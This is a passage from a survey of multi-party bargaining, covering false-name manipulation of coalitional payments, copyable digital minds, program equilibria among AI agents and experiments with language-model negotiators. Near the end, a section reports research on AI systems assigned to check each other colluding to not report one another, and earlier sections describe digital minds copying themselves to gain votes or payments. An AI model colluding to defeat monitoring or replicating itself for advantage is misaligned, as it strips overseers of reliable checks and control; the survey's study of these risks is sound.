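A group could instead pay parties for what they contribute to a joint project. In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues showed how parties can manipulate the standard ways of doing this, including the core, the nucleolus and the Shapley value. A list of what each coalition can earn doesn't show what happens when one party poses as several, so the researchers assigned earnings to sets of skills, which may include equipment and other resources. A party can hide some of its skills or divide them among several names, and several parties can pose as one. A party can't claim a skill it lacks, because the others would find out when it had to use it.

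Suppose a delivery job worth 1 requires a licence, a truck and a driver. One firm has the licence, and another has the truck and the driver. Neither can do the job alone, so both the Shapley value and the nucleolus give each firm 1/2. If the second firm registers its truck and driver under separate names, there are three equally necessary parties. Each gets 1/3, so the second firm gets 2/3 in total.

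Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule can prevent parties from gaining through false identities if it pays out everything and gives equal shares to interchangeable parties. Such a rule pays two interchangeable firms 1/2 each and three 1/3 each, so one of two firms can raise its total share from 1/2 to 2/3 by posing as two.

A group can avoid this problem by paying for each skill separately, whoever holds it. Splitting and merging then make no difference, but a member may gain by hiding a skill. Suppose the job needs only the licence and one truck, and the second firm owns two trucks. If it declares both, the Shapley value is 2/3 for the licence and 1/6 for each truck, so the firm gets 1/3. The core gives the trucks nothing, because either one can replace the other. If the firm hides one truck, it no longer competes with itself. The licence and the declared truck are then equally necessary,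 so both the Shapley value and the nucleolus give the firm 1/2.

Yokoo and colleagues designed the anonymity-proof core to stop all these tricks. It sets payments in advance for every set of skills that the parties might declare. For each set, the payments must be in the core when each skill counts as a separate party, and no party may gain by hiding a skill. In the truck example, a truck must therefore earn nothing even when the parties declare only one truck, since otherwise an owner of two trucks would hide one. An honest firm with a single truck also gets nothing, although the job can't go ahead without it.

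There may be no payments that meet these conditions. Yokoo and colleagues found a case with four skills where every set of skills has a non-empty core but the anonymity-proof core is empty. They also defined a "least" version of the anonymity-proof core that always exists, but it may let some groups gain by leaving.

Setting payments for every possible set of skills is also a lot of work, because the number of sets grows as fast as the number of coalitions. *A compact representation scheme for coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) gives a shorter way to write the payments down, but in the worst case the length of the description still grows exponentially.

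Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, proposed a rule that takes less computation. It calculates the Shapley value once, for the full list of skills. If the parties declare only some of the skills, the rule divides what those skills earn in proportion to their Shapley values from the full list. The licence and one truck would divide the pie in the ratio 2/3 to 1/6, which gives the truck 1/5. The owner of two trucks gets 1/3 by declaring both, so hiding one would reduce the owner's share.

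Under this rule, a skill may earn money even when it adds nothing to the skills the others have declared. Ohta and colleagues proved that any rule that pays out everything and makes hiding unprofitable must sometimes pay such a skill. In their example, skills 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, and so can skills 3 and 4, but no other pair earns anything. Any three or four skills also earn 1.

Suppose the parties declare skills 1, 2 and 4. Skill 4 adds nothing, so a rule that never pays for useless skills pays the full 1 for skills 1 and 2. A party with skills 1, 2 and 3 could get this 1 by hiding skill 3, so when the parties declare all four skills, skills 1, 2 and 3 must earn at least 1 in total. The same applies to every other set of three skills. Adding these four conditions counts the payment for each skill three times, so the payments for all four skills would have to total at least 4/3.

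All these rules assume that each skill is unique. Yokoo and colleagues left the case of several copies of the same skill for later work.

### Minds that can be copied

Unlike a false name, a copy of a digital mind might really be another party. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider future AI systems whose interests would matter morally in their own right. If such minds had the same political rights as humans, they could soon outvote humans and thereby control public spending and property law, because copying them requires only enough computer hardware.

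Equal payments raise the same problem. Suppose a government divides $1 million a month among 1,000 residents, who get $1,000 each. If one resident is a digital mind and makes 9,000 copies of itself, each payment falls to $100, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not for a human to live on. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a universal basic income would require either favouring humans or limiting how fast digital minds reproduce.

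In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) apply this reasoning to voting. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

How much a mind gains by copying itself depends on what its copies want. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI produces identically motivated agents if its goals are non-indexical, meaning they don't refer to the AI itself. Copies that all want to protect the same forest, for example, would vote as a bloc, while copies that each want money for themselves would be rivals. In the majority-rule example, A expects 0.94 of the pie if its two copies share its goal. If they don't, A is one of five separate members who each expect 0.20, which is less than the 0.33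 it would expect without copies. But even selfish copies may agree on some issues, such as a larger stipend for every digital mind.

Copies that start with the same goal may also come to want different things as their experiences differ. A group could give each copy a full vote once it has diverged enough from the original. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a creator could make copies that differ in many ways but still vote as the creator wants.

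### Rules that discourage copying

One remedy is to make identities expensive, but a low price may only add waste. Suppose two parties divide 100 in proportion to the number of identities each has, and every identity costs 1. In equilibrium, each creates 25 identities and still gets 50, but together they have spent half the surplus. If an identity costs 5, each party creates five and they again spend half. Ten parties would spend 90% of the surplus. The price prevents extra identities only if it is high enough that the first one isn't worth buying. With two parties whose first identity is free, this takes a price above 16.7. The group could collect the price as a fee to avoid losing the money, but a rich party might still buy votes.

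Identity checks can stop a person from registering twice. They do less to protect a vote among digital minds, because separate minds can be created to support the same cause.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their own voting power with their copies. If A makes two copies, each of the three has a third of a vote. Together they still have one vote, the same as B or C, so A gains nothing by copying itself. If the copies disagree with A, A has only a third of a vote. This rule fails if A can hide that it created the others. It also gives a copy less say than an otherwise identical mind that someone created from scratch.

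Shulman and Bostrom would judge such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans who could duplicate themselves. They expect that people would, just as people would accept quotas on reproduction or a requirement that parents set aside enough money for their children. Giving every copy a full vote instead could also lead to strict limits on copying. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copied human minds, objects that these limits would stop people from making copies they would find very useful.

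Paying in proportion to resources removes the incentive to split into several identities. A shareholder with 30 of a company's 100 shares gets 30% of the dividends whether the shares are held under one name or ten. This works for returns on an investment, but not for payments meant to meet people's needs, because those with the most resources would get the most.

Extra identities also give no advantage under unanimity if the rules assign both shares and turns to propose to the original parties. Where AI agents negotiate only on behalf of people or firms, a group can likewise give each person or firm one vote, however many agents they use. A firm could still register subsidiaries to get more votes, so the group would also have to check who owns each firm.

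## Conditional commitments and mutual inspection between AI agents

AI agents may be able to prove how they will decide, as well as who owns them. A person can't show others exactly how she will decide, but a program's owner can let others inspect its code. The owner can also write the program to act only if other programs meet certain conditions. Some researchers hope these abilities could help agents avoid many of the failures that people face when they bargain.

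### Programs that read one another

Suppose three firms use AI agents to decide whether to help pay for a shared database. Each contribution costs the contributor 10 and is worth 6 to every firm, so a firm loses 4 by contributing, whatever the others do. No firm contributes, so none gains anything, although each would gain 8 if all three contributed.

Now suppose each firm submits a program that can read the other two before it chooses. If all three submit the same program, which contributes if the other two are identical to it and otherwise refuses, all three contribute. If A instead submits a program that refuses, B's and C's programs will refuse too, and A gets nothing. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced this idea with a two-player example. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program.

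These programs compare texts because rules that respond to each other's choices can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

Tennenholtz also wrote a general program for any number of players. It contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the programs match, they carry out the plan. If one differs, the others punish its owner by limiting that player's payoff as much as they can. Any plan that gives each player at least as much as they could get under punishment is then an equilibrium. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

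Kalai and colleagues extended the two-player result with joint lotteries, which deal with indivisible stakes without a mediator. Suppose two parties want an item worth 10 that only one can have. If both insist, they fight and get 2 each; if both yield, neither gets it. Programs that randomise independently can give them at most 3.125 each on average. If each party instead submits a random number and the sum decides who yields, neither can bias the draw and each gets 5 on average.

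The method also works for larger groups, where joint lotteries can make punishment more effective. Suppose A sends goods along either of two roads and loses a shipment only if B and C both guard the road it takes. B and C stop a quarter of the shipments if each independently picks a road at random, but half if they use a joint lottery to pick the same road.

### When the programs differ

Exact matching is fragile because two people who write slightly different versions of the same program will end up punishing each other (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). With ten parties, all ten programs have to match.

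A program could instead contribute if it can prove that the others will, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed using simulation. With a small probability, say 10%, his program cooperates without checking. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would respond to it, and copies the response.

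With two parties, each simulation starts another 90% of the time, so the chain soon ends. With three, each simulation starts 1.8 others on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Simulating just one of the others, chosen at random, avoids this but can hide who broke the agreement. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, B and C can each either contribute, which gives all three parties 3, or keep 8. A can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If both contribute, everyone gets 6. If B keeps 8 while C contributes, B gets 11, or 8 after A's penalty, which is still more than 6. B's payoff falls to 5 only if C also stops contributing. But if A's program simulates C and finds C isn't contributing, A can't tell whether C is cheating or punishing B.

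Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating. This gives a folk theorem for any number of parties. They also prove that simulation without shared random numbers can't support every outcome that exact matching can.

### Revealing information on conditions

Being able to commit doesn't remove the problem of private information. Forges (2013) showed in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* that parties who can commit but can't prove what they know are still limited to outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting. Mailath and Postlewaite's result for large groups therefore still applies.

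In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) studied programs that also decide whether to reveal their owners' private information, which can be hidden but not faked. Each program reveals everything to programs in an agreed set and nothing to the rest. If one party submits a different program, the others withhold their information from that party but still share it among themselves, so they can coordinate a punishment.

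In their main example, countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and if they go to war, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. B has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong. A strong B would refuse any offer below 60, and a weak B would refuse any offer below 20. A does best by offering 20, which leads to war if B is strong.

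B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. A could then gain by attacking that point, and B would lose 15. A strong B therefore prefers war, which is worth 60 to it, to a settlement of 60 that an attack would reduce to 45.

With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals this information only if A's program commits A not to attack and to give B 65 if B is strong and 20 if B is weak. A then expects 71 instead of 68, a strong B gets 65 instead of 60, and there is no war. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that, for any number of parties, such programs can support every efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could get if the others punished it.

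In the flood wall example, 100 farms had only a 1.6% chance of building a worthwhile wall. With verified disclosure, they could build it whenever at least 25 farms would gain, because the gains of 25 farms are enough to cover the cost. If 50 would gain, each could pay $50 and still be $50 better off.

An owner still needs a reason to disclose and pay. If the others would build the wall without him, he would save $50 by refusing, so their programs have to abandon the project if anyone refuses. One faulty program could then stop the project, as a single lost reply can in Segal's takeover example.

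### What the agents must verify

The parties need to know that the code they read is the code that will run, and that the information it reveals is true. They also need to keep the code from giving away private information before the other side has met the conditions. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest storing strategy and private information in separate modules. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies inspect one another and report only what they have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

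Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents from different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, which is more practical but doesn't provide proof.

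Agents need to inspect each other less when an outside party enforces their agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate contracts before a game starts. A program enforces some of the contracts, and a judge interprets others from the text of the negotiation.

In a group, an agent must also know who has the right to release it from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that in simulated workplace chats, larger language models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to.

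### Which failures remain

Even with perfect verification, the parties would still have to choose among many possible agreements. Without commitment, the database game has one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. With programs that read one another and don't randomise, it has five possible outcomes: all three firms may contribute, none may, or any two may. If two contribute, they gain 2 each and the third gains 12.

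Suppose each firm submits a program that excuses that firm from paying and punishes any program that differs from it. No two programs match, so they all punish each other and nobody contributes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that there are so many equilibria that reaching one requires a lot of coordination. They think two parties who can talk first will probably choose the same contract. But three firms may each argue for their own exemption.

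An outside designer could limit the available commitments. Xiong (2019) claims in a preliminary draft that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome. But four of the five outcomes in the database game are efficient, because the firm that gains 12 would lose by contributing. Kalai and colleagues suggest allowing only commitments that lead to "fair" outcomes, but the parties may disagree about what is fair.

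The problem can get worse with four or more parties. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), players submit rules that respond to one another's actions, and everyone gets the worst payoff in the game if the rules don't lead to a single agreed outcome. Any combination of actions can then be an equilibrium, because the rules can be written so that any change by one player makes them contradictory. With four firms, one could lose 4 by paying for the database while the other three paid nothing. In a two-player equilibrium, each player must get at least what it can secure alone.

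Commitment also doesn't solve the problem of an empty core, because the core already assumes that coalitions can make binding agreements. Tennenholtz's program deters a single firm from leaving. But in Aivazian and Callen's example, two firms can submit programs that cooperate only with each other and get $2,000 each instead of $1,667. Bastianello and Ismail define a stronger equilibrium, in which no group can gain by jointly changing its rules, but it exists only under extra conditions.

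Commitment can help if the remaining parties can punish a coalition that leaves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that the core is largest when defined to account for such threats. In Ray and Vohra's pollution example, one of four regions could raise its payoff from 8 to 9.5 by staying out while the other three cooperated. If those three had committed to act separately after any departure, leaving would give the fourth region only 3.5, so it would stay.

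### Who commits first

That threat works only if the three regions make it before the fourth irrevocably commits to staying out. If the fourth commits first, the other three still do better by cooperating, and the fourth gets its 9.5. If all four commit to staying out at the same moment, each gets 3.5.

Bastianello and Ismail's proof that an equilibrium always exists has a similar structure. One player fixes an action, the next chooses one in response, and so on, with each player anticipating how the rest will respond. The proof works for any order of players, but the order can change the outcome.

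Even when agents can read each other's programs, one can gain by moving first and committing to a demand before it has read anything, provided that the others read its commitment before making their own. The three firms in Aivazian and Callen's example have a similar reason to hurry, because the first two to sign can leave out the third. Faster agents would sign sooner, but the result would be no fairer.

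Committing early can also be risky. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), players can add commitments but never withdraw them, and some goals are worth nothing until everyone has made the required commitments. A player who commits first may get nothing in return, like the developer who bought two of the three plots she needed. Conditional commitments avoid this risk, as conditional payments did for the developer.

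### Cheap negotiation and its dangers

Even if agents can't inspect one another, they may help people reach deals, because they can negotiate with far less time and effort than people can. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that this could let people settle many more conflicts through voluntary agreements. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He grants that computing, privacy protection and setting up the agents would still cost something, but thinks sceptics underestimate the savings, since agents don't get tired.

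This is a good argument about what Buchanan and Tullock called decision costs. An agent could easily consult a thousand residents about a flood wall, but that wouldn't give them a reason to answer honestly or to prefer one way of sharing the cost. Easier negotiation would also help breakaway coalitions form. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader objects that the result could be an arms race between agents. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

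Di Giovanni and Clifton worry that advanced AI agents may follow game theory more closely than people do, and so reproduce the failures it predicts. Agents trained only to get the most for their owners might lack human habits that can help a group settle on one division of money, such as discussing fairness first.

Even successful cooperation among agents can harm people outside the agreement. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems assigned by their developers to check one another's work. If the systems agree not to report each other, the check fails. The paper cites reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

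Duclaux and colleagues found in two-player experiments that programs could sustain more cooperation when they received more information about each other. The transparency that helps agents reach a treaty could therefore also help them collude, so the researchers suggest that developers control how much agents can learn about one another.

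## Experiments with language-model negotiators

Most AI agents that negotiate today are language models. They can't prove to one another how they will decide, so they bargain much as people do, by exchanging messages, making offers and voting. In experiments, groups of them often fail for simpler reasons than the ones in bargaining theory.

### Compromises that never reached a vote

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had one language model play all three members of a committee. Each member represents a group and has instructions to get it as many points as possible. The agenda setter picks one plan from a list, and all three members vote on it. If the plan fails, each group gets its reversion payoff. The agenda setter knows what every plan would pay every group, so, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, it does best to offer its favourite among the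 plans that can pass.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. In each game, only one of eight plans made all three groups better off. The two other members made counteroffers before the final offer. Ali ran each game under both decision rules, once showing the agenda setter only the plans they named and once showing their messages as well. This produced 24 final votes under each rule:

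| Decision rule | Offers that passed | Passed at one group's expense | Passed and made everyone better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | 0 | 2 |

Majority rule led to agreements that harmfully excluded some parties, and unanimity led to breakdowns in negotiation. The human committees in Miller and Vanberg's experiments did much better than GPT-4.1 under unanimity, but they could propose an equal split, while GPT-4.1 had to find the one suitable plan out of eight.

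The committee rarely adopted the compromise. Under unanimity, the agenda setter put it to a final vote only twice, and it passed both times. The other members never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers. In six further games where the groups' interests were aligned, the committee always adopted the best plan.

Ali then asked for new final offers in the recorded negotiations, without putting them to a vote. Ali showed some agenda setters how many groups would gain from each plan, reminded them how many votes they needed, and told them to assume that members vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the number of agenda setters offering the compromise rose from one to nine.

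The next experiments did include votes. Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba, played games with four plans under unanimity. The agenda setter's favourite plan always hurt one group, while two other plans helped everyone. The member whose group was at risk first asked publicly for a plan. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Agenda setter's group | Group at risk | Third group | Groups that gain |
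|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the member at risk | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered by the agenda setter | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Reversion point | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The member at risk voted no, so the agenda setter's group got 41. It could have had 57 from the other compromise.

In each of 60 games, Ali gave two copies of the agenda setter the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but gave only one copy the last column of the table. The committees reached mutually beneficial agreements in 6 games without the column and 31 with it, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% interval: 19 to 59). In an earlier set of 60 games, they reached such agreements in 1 game when the agenda setter had neither the column nor the reminder, and in 37 when it had both.

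The failure came from the offers, not the votes. In the later experiment's 120 votes, members approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the member at risk vetoed all 83 that would have hurt its group. That member looks like a holdout in the voting record, but in every game it had asked for a plan that would help everyone.

Even 31 out of 60 is close to chance, since an agenda setter choosing at random would have offered a mutually beneficial plan half the time. An agenda setter that always accepted the request would have offered one every time. The column may also have worked as a simple cue, because picking any plan marked "3" was enough to succeed.

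The voters' perfect record partly reflects how Ali chose the model, which first had to make at least 23 of 24 test decisions correctly and reject every losing offer when its vote was decisive. Voters also saw their own group's payoffs from the offer and from the reversion point side by side. The same model played all three roles, so the results may not hold for committees of different models.

Ali designed each experiment after seeing earlier results, and the statistics don't correct for all the comparisons he made. However, he fixed the main comparison in each Qwen experiment before collecting the data, so the increase from 6 to 31 is stronger evidence than the comparison of majority rule and unanimity, which was exploratory and covered only 12 conflict games.

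### Talks that end without agreement

Ali's agenda setter had only one chance to make a final offer. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) gave five agents 15 turns to negotiate a regulation. One agent was a public authority, which would decide any issues the parties left open. In two scenarios, banks and a public-interest group negotiated limits on bank trading. In a third, manufacturers, utilities and others negotiated over who would lose electricity first in an emergency.

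On each turn, one agent reads its private goals and the last five turns. It then supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counterproposal or leaves, and adds a short explanation. Under a fixed rule, the result is an agreement if at least two parties keep making concessions near the end, or if nearly all the final moves express support.

Andric ran each model 45 times under each available condition. The table shows how many runs ended in agreement:

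| Model | Standard prompt | Built-in reasoning | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | not available | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 1 of 180 | 0 of 135 | 141 of 180 |

Built-in reasoning, which lets a model think privately before it answers, made no difference to the outcomes, although it changed how some of the talks proceeded. GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek varied its moves and softened its position in 93% of the electricity runs, but at least one party was still rejecting a core demand at the end of each one.

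The ledger is a notebook with five headings: the agent's concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. The agent rewrites all five entries before each move, in at most five sentences each, and no other agent sees them.

Andric tested several explanations for the ledger's effect, mostly with Gemini. Agents that had as much room to write but no ledger still failed in every run. So did agents with general-purpose notebooks, agents told to think privately in any form they liked, and agents given a ready-made summary of everyone's concessions. A ledger that avoided the word "concession" still worked. The effect seems to depend on agents writing their own notes about the negotiation, but Andric does not claim to know why this helps.

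Andric ran simple programs with fixed strategies under the same rules to answer the objection that the agents had little reason to agree, since the authority would settle everything without penalty to them. Programs that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Programs that never conceded always failed to agree. Programs that conceded only after another had done so also always failed, because each waited for another to go first.

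This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was worth more than the authority's decision. The scenarios have no numerical payoffs, so the surplus can't be measured. Every scenario also has five agents, so the results can't show whether a pair would have done better. Andric was testing whether models can stand in for people in simulations. He considers the ledger unrealistic too, because almost every run with it ended in compromise, whereas real negotiations of this kind reach full consensus about a third of the time.

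### Five parties and a saboteur

Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues built an early testbed for larger groups of language models in 2023. Several parties negotiate a package of issues. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total score it will accept. One party leads the talks and chooses the final deal. Some versions include a greedy or hostile party.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapted these games so that the parties take turns making proposals and vote on each one. Five parties negotiate over issues such as a project's budget and location, and a deal needs four votes within 15 rounds. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. The same five parties play 20 different games in a row, and each game has at least one deal acceptable to all four honest parties.

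In Miettinen and Vanberg's theory, requiring all votes but one removes delay because the group can leave out any party that demands too much. But here, whenever the saboteur votes no, all four honest parties must vote yes for a proposal to pass, so each of them has a veto.

In the main version, two of the honest parties have instructions to bargain hard and two to seek agreement. Results varied greatly between models:

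| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 68% |

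Agents can reach agreement often and still make bad decisions, as GPT-5.4 Mini did without reasoning. DeepSeek's result is more encouraging, because its agents nearly always reached a deal and almost never accepted less than their minimum, even with five parties, one of them a saboteur.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on the Gemini and Grok models with reasoning, which had more room to improve. Unlike Ali's agenda setters, their agents often made suitable offers, but these usually failed in the vote. Of the proposals that came from an honest party and met every honest party's minimum, only 9% passed with Gemini and 11% with Grok. The hard bargainers rejected 72% of the offers that met their own minimum with Gemini and 81% with Grok. When the parties did agree, they took more than 12 rounds on average. Much of this delay comes from the experiment's design, since the researchers instructed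 the hard bargainers to hold out for more than their minimum.

Some agents also misjudged how much their own votes mattered. In one example, an agent rejected a deal because it expected the saboteur to reject it too and thought its own vote would make no difference. The deal needed four yes votes, so it could still pass without the saboteur, but only if every other agent voted for it.

The researchers then let agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game and carry the ratings into the next. By the fifth game, at least 82.5% of these assessments gave the saboteur the lowest rating. The ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement. Grok reached agreement more often when the instructions also explained how to use the ratings when making offers and voting. In games with one hard bargainer rather than two, these instructions raised its agreement rate from 45.5% to as much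 as 68.5%. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately under some methods but benefited less.

The explanation helped only when the ratings contained real information. With the same instructions but random ratings, neither model reached significantly more agreements than it did without ratings. An agent may therefore have information about who is blocking a deal and still fail to change its own vote.

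### Pairs of models and comparisons with people

We could learn little about the effect of group size from these failures if pairs of models failed just as often. Two-party negotiations are also where firms have begun to use such agents. Liang and Xu (2026) mention in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The pairs agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay.

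However, they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. With the experiment's discount factors, they lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to this delay. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, not as an estimate of real losses from delay. Agents that exchange offers within seconds might lose very little.

The strongest models took slightly longer than the weakest but achieved 98.9% of the surplus before delay costs, compared with 91% for the weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. As in Rubinstein's model, patience strongly affected who got more. The discount factors stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design explained. When both sides used the same model, the buyer got an average of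 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

Pairs of agents can also fail to use what they know about each other's preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what the other side wanted in a negotiation over several features of a deal. The agents understood these preferences early and accurately, but this did not reliably improve their results. Similarly, Ali's agenda setters saw everyone's payoffs and still offered plans that one member was bound to reject.

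More capable models may do better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exercises from a business-school negotiation course. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students.

Language models may also do no worse than people when they bargain in groups. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and specialised Bayesian statistical agents. All of them played a game in which several players trade chips without full information about one another, and the artificial agents had the same starting conditions as the people. Language models achieved 62% of the possible surplus and people 59%, although GPT-4o and the human players used very different strategies.

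Both groups left more than a third of the surplus unclaimed. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out fully efficient trade in many settings with private information. A low score in such a game therefore doesn't by itself show that the players reasoned badly.

### Adding more agents

Liang and Xu's pairs agreed 98.9% of the time and a group of five agreed 47% of the time, but this difference doesn't show that group size matters. The pairs had no saboteur and no instructions to hold out, and they used different models from the group of five. Isolating the effect of group size requires experiments that vary it within a single design.

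*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 language-model agents could agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has 50 rounds to settle on one of these starting numbers. The game stops when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, and it succeeds only if all the agents then hold the same number. The agents have no preference for any number, so they lose nothing by giving in.

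Even so, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16, and in most failures the agents ran out of time. The choice of model mattered more than the size of the group. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention that some agents might be malicious, and in 59.1% when it did.

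This task tests coordination, because there is no surplus to divide. It resembles choosing among many equilibria. A rule such as "take the lowest number" would solve it immediately for any number of agents. Both models were small, so larger ones might find such a rule more easily.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied how agents sort themselves into teams. They ran 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. An outcome is stable here if no agent would rather join another team or work alone. The core has a different requirement, that no group of agents would rather leave together, and an outcome can meet either requirement without the other.

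With a standard prompt, 41.8% of outcomes were stable. A prompt that guided the agents through a comparison of possible teams raised this to 73.2%. Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Most of that fall could reflect the larger number of agents to satisfy. If each agent independently had the same chance of being content, 82.3% stability with four agents would imply about 61% with ten.

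The surplus per party also changes with team size in this experiment, because Guo and colleagues subtract a coordination penalty that grows faster than the number of members. In their worked example, a team of two earns 0.21 in total and a team of three earns 0.07. By the same formula, each of the three agents would earn about 0.3 alone, so none has a reason to join a team.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, tested over 30 models in more than 5,000 games about dividing items, negotiating treaties and choosing public projects, with up to ten agents. More capable models increased the total gain but also took more from weaker ones. Treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when the agents differed in capability. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their results. A 2026 Princeton thesis with the same title describes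 its experiments with more than two agents as preliminary. Those experiments suggest that a capable agent's advantage can persist in larger groups, and sometimes grow, because the agent can influence which agreement the others expect and which coalitions form.

To isolate the effect of the number of parties, an experiment would have to add parties while keeping the decision rule and the surplus per party the same. None of these studies is known to have done this. Berdoz and colleagues kept the rule fixed but had no surplus, and Guo and colleagues changed the value per member as well as group size. Ali's committee could be adapted by having the same model play in groups of two, three and six under unanimity, with the same average gain per party and the same proportion of plans that benefit everyone.
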